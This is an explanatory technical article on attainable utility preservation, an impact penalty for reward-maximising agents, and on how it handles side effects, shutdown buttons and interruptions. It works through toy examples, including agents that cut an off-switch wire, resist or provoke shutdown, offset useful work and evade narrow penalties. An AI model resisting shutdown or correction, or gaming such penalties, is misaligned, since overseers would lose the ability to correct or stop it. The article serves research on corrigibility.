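# Attainable utility preservation and its treatment of shutdown buttons and interruptions

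## The two problems: side effects and the off-switch

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of artificial agents that maximise a reward. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals, including goals that nobody has set it. Alexander Turner of Oregon State University proposed the method in 2018, in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and argued that the penalty also removes an agent's motive to resist shutdown. Side effects and resistance to shutdown are separate problems with largely separate literatures, and a method may do well on one and badly on the other.

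### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings during a task and that its reward doesn't account for. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot rewarded for bringing parts to a workbench quickly. An expensive machine stands on the shortest route, but the reward contains no term for it, so a robot that is working correctly scores higher by knocking the machine over and arriving two seconds sooner than by going around it. Dario Amodei and colleagues argued more generally in 2016 that an objective covering one aspect of an environment can amount to indifference about the others, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

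The obvious remedy is to correct the reward afterwards. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a game of several rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows the behaviour that maximises it, and the designers see what went wrong and write a better function for the next round. The agent's performance over all the rounds is judged by the reward the designers should have written. Some mistakes do little harm in this game, since a robot that goes to the wrong bench in one round can go to the right one in the next. But if the robot breaks a machine, and the corrected reward is for making widgets that only that machine could make, then no behaviour scores well, however accurate the correction.

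The designers do not know in advance what the correct reward is. AUP works around this by relying on the fact that damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and ruined equipment interferes with every goal that needs that equipment. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a wide range of arbitrary goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even without information about which one that is.

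The designers must also still be able to correct the agent. If it hides from them or disables its off-switch, they get only one attempt at designing it correctly.

### Rewards and Q-values in a world of three squares

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, a rule that gives the next state (or the probability of each next state) for every state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by γ once for each step of delay.

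Suppose an agent lives in a world of three squares in a row, and the state is the square it occupies. It can step left, step right or do nothing (the no-op, written ∅). It earns 1 for each step that ends in square 3 and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. An agent that starts in square 3 and stays there forever therefore collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

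The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Stepping right from square 2 earns a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a square worth 10, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Doing nothing in square 2 delays these rewards by one step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other values are calculated in the same way.

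| Agent stands in | Step left | Do nothing (∅) | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | – | 8.1 | 9 |
| Square 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Square 3 | 9 | 10 | – |

The best action in each square is the one with the highest number in its row. An agent can find these numbers without knowing the rules of its world. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent starts with guesses. After each step, it moves its guess for the action it just took towards the right-hand side of the formula.

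Each reward function has its own Q-values. If the agent earned its reward of 1 in square 1 instead, the table would be mirrored. Stepping from square 2 to square 3, which has a Q-value of 10 under the original reward, would then have a Q-value of 8.1, compared with 9 for doing nothing. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the most it could score on that goal if it pursued it from now on. AUP's penalty adds up changes in attainable utility, such as this drop from 9 to 8.1, over a set of auxiliary rewards.

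### Why a reward maximiser protects its off-switch

The same world can also have an off-switch. After shutdown the agent earns nothing, whatever its reward function. The wire from the button runs through square 2, and the agent cuts it by stepping there. Suppose the agent is in square 3 when the operator reaches for the button, and shutdown takes effect at the end of the current step. If the agent stays, it earns 1 and then nothing more. If it steps left, it earns 0 for that step, then goes back and earns 1 per step from then on, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. An agent that maximises this reward cuts the wire, although the reward has no term for wires or buttons.

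Cutting the wire can be the better choice even when the press is uncertain. If the press comes with probability p, and only at this step, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p. Cutting the wire is worth 9 whether or not the press comes, so it is better whenever p exceeds one ninth.

The result depends little on the details of the example. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observe that for almost any goal, an agent can achieve more if it keeps operating. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For the same reason, an agent that maximises some function U has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U, even if it is intelligent enough to realise that they intended the replacement function all along. Simple programs do not pose this problem, because they cannot consider disabling their shutdown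 code.

### Criteria for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. As a test case they ask what the goal of an agent with a shutdown button would have to achieve, and they list five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
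4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its task.

It is difficult to remove an agent's incentive to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed without creating an incentive to cause the press. Soares and colleagues prove this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. To illustrate the proof, suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth c, and the programmers press with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 of the 10, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Leaving the probability unchanged is worth 5 + 0.5c, lowering it is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and raising it is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press if c is below 7.75 and tries to cause it if c is above 10.25. Between those values it does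 neither, but this range narrows as the agent has to give up less to change the probability, and shrinks to c = 10 when it has to give up nothing.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, because an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button might do damage on purpose so that the programmers press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this criterion, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage a shutdown request. Turner and colleagues agree with Soares and colleagues, and want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down.

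It is also hard to design an agent that is fully devoted to its task but still builds obedient subagents. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to a stop signal takes time and computing power that the task alone would not justify. Requiring obedience above all else also fails, because the agent could then pour resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

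The same paper considers explicit penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button and building agents without one. It finds such penalties generally unsatisfactory because the agent still has an incentive to resist shutdown, and will search for ways to do so that the penalties' definitions don't cover. This is a warning for methods like AUP, which also relies on a penalty. AUP differs in that it has no list of forbidden acts and penalizes any action according to its effect on attainable utilities. Much of the case for AUP depends on whether this difference is enough to avoid the same problem.

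### Four properties and a checklist

Words such as "corrigible" and "interruptible" cover several properties, and an agent can have one without the others. An agent accepts shutdown if it stops on command and takes no step to prevent the command. It can do so only because preventing the command would leave it with a lower expected value. In the world of three squares, with a 5% chance of a press, staying is worth 9.55 and cutting the wire 9, so the agent leaves the wire alone. The possible press still lowers its expected value by 0.45, and it would cut the wire if it could reach it without a detour. Some definitions are even weaker. The one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) requires only that the agent end up in a shutdown state, which an agent can do after resisting for a while.

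Indifference to shutdown is a stronger property. An indifferent agent has no incentive to prevent or cause shutdown, so it would give up nothing to make shutdown more or less likely.

Interruptions raise a different issue, because the agent resumes afterwards and may have learnt something from the halt. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that Q-learning already qualifies and that Sarsa, a related method, needs only an easy change. Q-learning qualifies because it values an action by the best that could follow, even if an operator then forces the agent to do something else. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, distinguishes its own subject, when the best policy lets a human switch the agent off, from Orseau and Armstrong's, when switching the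 agent off leaves its learning undisturbed. The distinction matters for AUP because shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, while a short halt may leave most of them nearly unchanged.

Lastly, an agent can stop when told to and still leave a hazard behind. If the agent on the building site releases its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first dismantle whatever it has begun, parts of it have to stay active for hours or days. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt made harmless shutdown a separate requirement in 2023, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes. Recent guidance for developers also covers more than stopping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and it makes whoever controls the execution environment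 responsible for undoing effects where necessary.

For AUP these distinctions come down to four questions:

- Acceptance: when shutdown is coming, does the agent leave the switch alone and stop?
- Indifference: is the agent free of any incentive, however small, to prevent shutdown or to cause it?
- Interruption: does the agent put up with a halt that ends, without learning to avoid such halts or to seek them?
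- Harmless stopping: if someone stops the agent halfway through a plan, is the world safe in the state in which the agent leaves it?

The remaining criteria of Soares and colleagues apply to every item. An agent fails if it gets a subagent to do what it must not do itself. An agent is also useless if it passes only by never doing anything.

### How hard the criteria are to meet together

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. The theorems cover a wider class of agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, which concern agents that maximise expected utility.

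The First Theorem applies to an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these options differ only in how likely they make a press. It assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, ranks prospects consistently and regardless of what other options are available, treats equally good prospects as interchangeable, and favours better odds of whatever it prefers. It also assumes that the agent places no value on manipulating the button, or on refraining, for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it has any preference for an unpressed button, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers a pressed one.

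The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents often have such preferences, assuming that for any two prospects they either prefer one or count them as exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may operate for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and for any fixed length of operation it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If a short run with three facts ties with a long run with two, then a short run with four facts must beat that same long run. The agent can therefore be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has a preference in at least 30. Many of these preferences can give it a motive to tamper with the button.

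The Third Theorem drops the assumption that the agent can tamper with the button without giving anything up. It still assumes that the agent can compare all prospects consistently, and shows that an agent willing to give up some success now for more success later will, in some cases, also give up success now to control the button later. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will forgo the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more. In the world of three squares, γ represents patience. If the button is certain to be pressed, the agent in square 3 gains by cutting the wire only if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, which means γ must be above 0.5. With a lower γ it leaves the wire alone, but it would also choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 at the next step, so few people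 would find it useful.

The shutdown problem may still have a solution, but a safe agent must violate at least one of the assumptions. Thornley examined each one and found none for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that doing so would help. AUP targets the assumption that manipulation carries no penalty of its own. It penalises changes in attainable utilities, and disabling an off-switch usually changes them a great deal. Thornley doubts that a trained aversion to manipulation can give real assurance. The aversion might be too narrow, so that the agent finds a method it wasn't trained to avoid, or too weak to outweigh a large enough gain. AUP has some protection against narrowness because its penalty comes from a formula and needs no examples of bad behaviour. Whether the penalty is strong enough still depends on the numbers the designer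 chooses.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the more general claim that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot satisfy all five criteria across a broad class of environments. AUP includes its penalty in a single reward, so if the claim holds, AUP cannot satisfy all five across that class.

### Where AUP came from

AUP grew out of research on impact measures, which are formulas for penalising an agent according to how much it changes its world. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising changes in features of the world's state. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises any loss in the range of states the agent can still reach. Turner had tried whitelisting, in which designers list the permitted changes. In his 2018 post, he shifted the focus from effects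 on the world to the agent's ability to achieve goals. He went through a list of properties that an impact measure should have and claimed that AUP was both "corrigible" and "shutdown-safe". He based the first claim partly on proofs about a simple off-switch. Shutdown safety means that a plan should not have a high impact if someone disables the agent midway, and he supported this claim with an informal argument that an agent on standby affects the world much as a disabled one does. In their 2019 paper, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli simplified the mathematics, tested the method in small grid worlds, and concluded more cautiously that their results suggest AUP agents are "significantly easier to correct". By 2021, Turner said on the podcast AXRP that he was less hopeful about impact penalties as a safeguard for very capable systems, because he expected competing firms to keep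 raising the amount of impact they allow.

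## Computing the penalty for one action

An AUP agent calculates a penalty for each action it could take next, always by comparison with doing nothing. The designer supplies a primary reward R and a finite set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to Rₙ, and the agent learns a Q-function for each auxiliary reward. It can then look up its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal after taking action a and after taking the no-op. It subtracts one from the other, drops any minus sign and adds up the results. In the 2019–2020 version of AUP, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

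Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The penalty counts a gain in attainable utility as much as a loss of the same size. Other impact measures count only losses or use a different baseline.

This example returns to the world of three squares, with γ = 0.9 and the agent in square 2. The agent's primary reward is still 1 for each step that ends in square 3. The designer adds one auxiliary reward for steps that end in square 1 and another for steps that end in square 2.

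| Auxiliary reward | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of stepping right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending in square 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 for ending in square 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Sum | 19 | 17.1 | 1.9 |

The penalty for stepping right is 1.9. This figure means little by itself, because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Doubling both auxiliary rewards would double the penalty without changing how an agent would go about earning either of them. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a reference amount. The designer can use the penalty of some mild action, or the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

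Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The scale has to stay above zero, which positive auxiliary rewards guarantee. In the example it is 19, so the scaled penalty is 0.1. The agent multiplies this by the weight λ and subtracts the result from its primary reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, stepping right earns 1 − 0.067 = 0.933. Stepping left earns no primary reward and changes both attainable utilities by 1, so its total is about −0.07. Doing nothing earns 0. The agent therefore steps right and stays in square 3, where it earns 1 per step with no penalty.

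λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the primary reward might be. At λ = 0, the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

The discount factor affects how heavily ordinary movement is penalized. In this example the scaled penalty for stepping right is 1 − γ, so it is 0.5 for γ = 0.5, 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. A patient agent loses almost nothing by standing one square further from a goal. If a door locks behind the agent when it enters square 3, both auxiliary goals become unattainable, the penalty is 19, and the scaled penalty is 1. The scaled penalty would be 1 for any γ, so a patient agent is penalized far more for an irreversible step than for a harmless one.

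Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo and about 4.1 for a change that takes five. It approaches 10 as the number of steps grows.

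### Learning the Q-functions

The agent can learn all its Q-functions at the same time. After each step from s to s′, it applies the same rule to every auxiliary reward and then to R_AUP itself:

Target = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

New Qᵢ(s, a) = old Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (target − old Qᵢ(s, a))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the guess moves toward the target. Suppose the agent steps right from square 2, and its current guess for that step under the square-1 reward is 5. Its highest guess for any action in square 3 is 9, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With α = 0.5, the guess moves halfway to the target, from 5 to 6.55.

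Because the target uses the best value available in the next state, the agent can learn how well it could achieve an auxiliary goal without pursuing it. A single walk through the squares improves the estimates for every goal.

The penalty changes as the auxiliary Q-functions change, so the agent is learning to maximise a reward that keeps shifting. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty, the AUP reward and the Q-function for the AUP reward still converge with probability 1. Their theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it requires a scale that converges and stays positive. It also requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, namely that the agent keeps exploring while it gradually shifts to the best actions, and that α shrinks at a suitable rate. Their experiments use α = 1 throughout, which the theorem doesn't cover, but replacing an old guess entirely does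 little harm in a world where the same action always has the same result.

The eventual convergence of the agent's value estimates does not prevent accidents during training. If all the estimates start out equal, every penalty starts at zero, including the penalty for wrecking an expensive machine. Turner and colleagues leave accidents during training to other methods and consider only optimal behaviour after the agent has learnt its values.

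### Which changes of units matter

Dividing by the scale removes the effect of some arbitrary choices of units, but not all. Suppose the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by a positive number c and then adds a constant b. The penalty is multiplied by c, and b cancels out because it changes Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅) by the same amount. If the scale is the penalty of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, so the AUP reward doesn't change.

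If the scale is the total attainable utility, b does not cancel out. Adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards in the three squares raises each Q-value by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The unscaled penalty for stepping right is still 1.9, but the scale rises from 19 to 39, so the scaled penalty falls from 0.1 to just under 0.05. It falls even though the best way to pursue either auxiliary goal is the same as before.

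If the designer multiplies the primary reward by c, λ must also be multiplied by c to keep the agent's best behaviour the same. Whether λ = 0.67 makes the agent cautious or reckless therefore depends on the size of the primary reward.

### Why finishing a task costs λ

In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earns a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the episode ends there. It can earn no auxiliary reward after that, so its attainable utilities for the last step are all zero. With the total attainable utility as the scale, the penalty is

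|0 − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |0 − Qₙ(s, ∅)| = Scale(s)

The step that reaches the goal and ends the episode has a scaled penalty of 1, whatever the auxiliary rewards are, so it earns 1 − λ. This is 0.33 when λ = 0.67 and −0.5 when λ = 1.5. Standing still earns 0, so an agent with λ above 1 never ends the episode by reaching the goal. The penalty is the same for completing a job as for breaking down permanently, because both put every auxiliary goal out of reach.

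The threshold is 1 because the agent receives the goal's reward of 1 only once. A single reward of 5 would raise the threshold to 5. Rewards that continue raise it further, as in the locking door example. Entering square 3 earns 1 − λ, and the later steps are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of 10 − λ. (The auxiliary rewards must also include a tiny reward in square 3, or the scale there would be zero.) Staying outside earns nothing, so the agent locks itself in unless λ is above about 10. At γ = 0.99, λ would have to be above about 100. The agent is penalized only once for an irreversible step, while the primary reward it gains may continue indefinitely. A higher γ reduces the penalty for harmless movement, but it also makes this one-time penalty easier to outweigh.

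### The 2018 version and its budget

Turner's original version subtracts penalties from the score of a whole plan. The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each possible history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. In place of a chosen set of auxiliary rewards, the penalty uses every utility function that a computer program could calculate:

Penalty(a) = sum over all u of 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |Q_u after a − Q_u after ∅|

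Here ℓ(u) is the length of the program for u in bits, so simple goals count most. Q_u is the best expected score on u over a fixed number of later steps. Before comparing these scores, the agent imagines doing nothing for the rest of the plan, which gives slow effects time to appear. It also compares them immediately after the action, in case an effect fades, and uses the larger result.

The divisor comes from a small reference action. Turner imagined a device that spends a tiny amount of energy on making one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending that signal is the impact unit, and the designer allows the agent N of these units:

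Final utility = utility of the plan − (sum of its penalties) / (N · impact unit)

No plan can score above 1 before penalties, and doing nothing cannot score below 0, so the agent rejects any plan whose penalties add up to more than N impact units.

Three more rules protect the budget. An agent could enlarge its budget by making the reference action more disruptive, so any action that it expects to raise the impact unit receives a penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can earn. If the unit falls to zero, every action except the no-op receives the same penalty, so the agent stops. Past penalties also carry over to later plans. Otherwise, an agent that pressed a mildly harmful button and kept having bad luck would start each new plan with a full budget and could keep pressing the button indefinitely.

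| | 2018 version | 2019–2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in the penalty | All computable utility functions | A finite set of auxiliary rewards |
| Weights | Larger for simpler goals | Equal |
| Time horizon | A fixed number of steps | Unlimited, discounted by γ |
| Divisor | N times the impact unit | The scale |
| Effect of the setting | A larger N makes the agent bolder | A larger λ makes it more cautious |
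| Penalty comes off | The score of a plan, at most 1 | The reward for each step |

The main reason for the changes was practical. No computer can add up infinitely many utility functions, and Turner acknowledged in 2018 that he did not know how to make the calculation tractable while keeping the properties he wanted. Q-learning can handle a short list of rewards. The scale can still be the penalty of a reference action, in which case setting λ to 1/N reproduces the old weighting. But the change removes the budget. Discounted rewards can add up to 10 or 100, as they do behind the locking door, so λ only sets how heavily impact counts against reward.

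For larger environments, Turner drops the scale and takes an average:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Averaging keeps the penalty from growing with the number of auxiliary rewards. Without the scale, however, the penalty for finishing a task is no longer fixed at λ. With the two auxiliary rewards in the three squares, the penalty for ending an episode from square 2 would be 9.5λ at γ = 0.9, and more at a higher γ. In the experiments with this formula, λ rises during training, by default from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent focuses on its task first. If λ is too large too early, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

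### A paint bucket and a closet

Turner worked through the 2018 calculation for an agent next to a paint bucket and a closet that it can enter but not leave. The agent can do nothing, knock over the bucket and paint the square to its right, or enter the closet. Its own goal is to have the square painted. The penalty uses four goals, each weighted 1/4 and scored 1 if achieved and 0 if not. The table gives the best score the agent can still reach on each goal after each action.

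| Goal | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square is not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is not in the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Painting changes one entry compared with doing nothing, so its penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet changes two entries, so its penalty is 1/2. The budget is N = 1 and the impact unit is 0.5, so the agent divides both penalties by 0.5.

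- Doing nothing has a utility of 0 and no penalty, for a final utility of 0.
- Painting has a utility of 1 and a scaled penalty of 1/2, for a final utility of 1/2.
- Entering the closet has a utility of 0 and a scaled penalty of 1, for a final utility of −1.

The agent paints the square and then does nothing. With N = 2, painting would score 3/4. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.2, it would score −1/4, so the agent would leave the bucket alone.

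Painting has a penalty only because the list includes the goal of an unpainted square. If the list contained just "painted" and "in the closet", the penalty for painting would be zero, while entering the closet would still have a penalty. The penalty depends on which goals are in the list, and in the 2019–2020 version the designer has to choose them.

### Choosing the auxiliary rewards

Turner and colleagues mostly use random auxiliary rewards, which require no knowledge of the task. They generate each one by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every possible state of the world. These rewards contain no information about which effects people would mind, so it is surprising that they can discourage harmful effects.

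In the grid-world experiments, five random rewards were enough for the penalty to discourage side effects. The proposed explanation is that attainable utilities are correlated, even for goals that seem unrelated. For example, a morning's hiking delays a trip to the airport and also takes time away from learning woodworking. Without such correlations, a designer would presumably have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble an instruction to avoid side effects.

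This evidence is suggestive but limited. Turner repeats the figure of five auxiliary rewards in his thesis, but in its conclusion he says the same grid worlds needed over a dozen. In a larger environment, a single auxiliary reward gave the best results. Turner treats the correlation as a hypothesis and says he has not fully answered how many rewards are needed or why AUP works.

When the auxiliary rewards are uniformly random, the penalty tends to be larger the more options the agent loses. This fits the case of a factory robot that breaks a machine, but it fits less well when harming people removes few of the agent's options. For example, a household robot that throws away an old photograph can still do nearly everything it could before, even if the owner minds a great deal.

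Rewards related to the task could fill some of these gaps. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The designer would keep the three Q-functions as auxiliaries and give the agent a more ambitious primary reward. The agent would then have a reason to avoid breaking vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment, and the designer would not have to write a separate penalty for each kind of accident. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few such rewards would be enough even when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. These rewards would still protect only what affects those skills, and the Q-functions would have to stay accurate in the new job.

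A much narrower choice is a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. At γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 10 for an agent that stays on and 0 after shutdown. Turner and colleagues use this reward to analyse an off-switch, which it suits because its attainable utility depends only on whether the agent stays on. By itself, it doesn't penalize other side effects. A robot that spills paint or breaks a machine can still stay on, so its attainable utility remains 10 and its penalty is zero. Another option is to use the agent's own primary reward as the only auxiliary reward.

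### The "no free attainable utility" theorem

In 2018 Turner also gave a theorem to support the claim that an agent cannot avoid the penalty entirely. If an action changes the agent's attainable score on its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the attainable score on at least one other utility function. Turner reasoned that an action that makes certain favourable observations more likely also helps other goals that score those observations highly.

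The theorem is true, but it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous action from a trivial one, because some utility function's attainable score changes whenever the agent does anything at all. For example, halving every score in the agent's own utility function gives a different utility function, whose attainable score changes by half as much. Another example is the function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent takes this particular action now, and 0 to every other history. Its attainable score is 1 after the action and 0 after the no-op, even if the action achieves nothing.

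It also does not show that the penalty will be large. In the 2018 version, a goal whose program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, and longer programs have even smaller weights. If the only goals that change have long programs, the penalty is above zero but may be negligible. In the 2019–2020 version, the penalty can be zero, because the goals that change may not be among the auxiliary rewards. For example, if the only auxiliary reward is 1 while the agent is switched on, the agent in square 2 can step right without any penalty, although the step raises its attainable primary reward from 9 to 10.

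The theorem also does not explain the penalty for painting in the closet example. If the agent waits, it can still paint at the next step, so its attainable score on its own goal is 1 either way and the theorem does not apply. The penalty comes from the opposite goal, which Turner had put on the list.

Turner later proved that, before scaling, the average penalty over all the rewards the designer might draw is at least as large as the change in the agent's average attainable utility. The penalty can be well above this minimum because gains and losses cancel in the average utility, but both add to the penalty. For example, with one auxiliary reward for each of the three squares, stepping right from square 2 changes the attainable utilities by −0.9, −1 and +1. Their average falls by only 0.3, while the average penalty is about 0.97.

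A designer who draws only a few rewards gets an estimate of this average penalty. Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to calculate how many draws make the estimate reliable. Even with unlimited draws, the guaranteed minimum penalty depends on how much the action changes the agent's average ability across random goals. If an action makes the agent much better at its own goal but barely changes that average, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero.

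## Choosing the baseline and which changes count

Designing an impact penalty requires choosing a baseline, which is the situation an action's result is compared with, and a deviation measure, which is the rule for which changes count. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examined the two choices separately in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and traced different kinds of bad behaviour to each. AUP uses stepwise inaction as its baseline and counts both increases and decreases in attainable utility. With a different baseline or deviation measure, an agent with the same auxiliary rewards and λ can still disable its off-switch.

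### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes things. Otherwise the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause. For example, a clock's hands move whatever the agent does, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the clock. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They tested for it in a grid world modelled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can knock the dish off the belt or leave it alone, and both routes take the same number of steps. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with an attainable-utility penalty removed the dish before the customer could eat it, whereas an agent with no penalty left it alone most of the time.

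Another baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work to get back to the baseline. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items that someone has thrown away by mistake. It saves a vase and collects the reward. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so the robot incurs a penalty at every step while the vase is whole. It therefore throws the vase away. Krakovna and colleagues built a similar grid world with a vase on a conveyor belt. With most of the penalties they tried, this baseline led the agent to take the vase off the belt and then put it back. The clear exceptions were penalties that ignored reversible changes, because lifting the vase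 off the belt then incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset.

Stepwise inaction compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the agent's current situation. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent incurs one penalty for the rescue and has no reason to reverse it. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proved in 2018 that no later action can cancel an earlier penalty, because the total is a sum of absolute values, which never shrinks. People's reactions also become part of the baseline as soon as they occur. If a colleague fills the rescued vase with flowers, an agent that compares this with the world where it never acted may have a reason to stop the colleague, because that world has no flowers. Under stepwise inaction, the colleague adds the flowers even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes them.

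Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals. The starting state fits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The never-acted baseline fits a world that will come to suit their goals through processes already under way. Stepwise inaction fits a world that people keep rearranging in response to the agent, for example by switching it off when it misbehaves.

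Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step that ends with a vase intact. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utility is 10 while the vase is safe. If the agent drops the vase from a tall building, and it stays intact for this step and the next, the attainable utility immediately falls to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because the agent can no longer save it. The penalty is 8.1. But if the agent puts the vase on a moving belt, it could still lift the vase off at the next step, so the attainable utility remains 10 and the penalty is zero. The agent then does nothing, which never has a penalty, and the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. Both research groups address this with rollouts, in which the agent simulates several steps of doing nothing before it makes the comparison.

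### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by how easily the agent can still get to other states of the world. If the quickest route from one state to another takes k steps, the reachability of the second state is γᵏ. If there is no route, it is 0. (Where chance is involved, it is the expected value of γᵏ under the best policy.)

One could penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) gives the example of a waste plant that permanently pollutes a nearby lake, which such a penalty would discourage. But every irreversible act would receive the same maximum penalty, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the consequence in a grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer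 route and push it sideways. The sideways push is not fully reversible either, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss of reachability over all states:

RR(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

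Here s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline state. Taking the maximum with 0 discards any gains. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so pushing it there has a much larger penalty than pushing it sideways.

The following table gives the reachabilities for an agent in the middle of the three squares, with γ = 0.9. In the last column, a door locks behind the agent when it enters square 3.

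| State to reach | After doing nothing | After stepping right | After stepping right, door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
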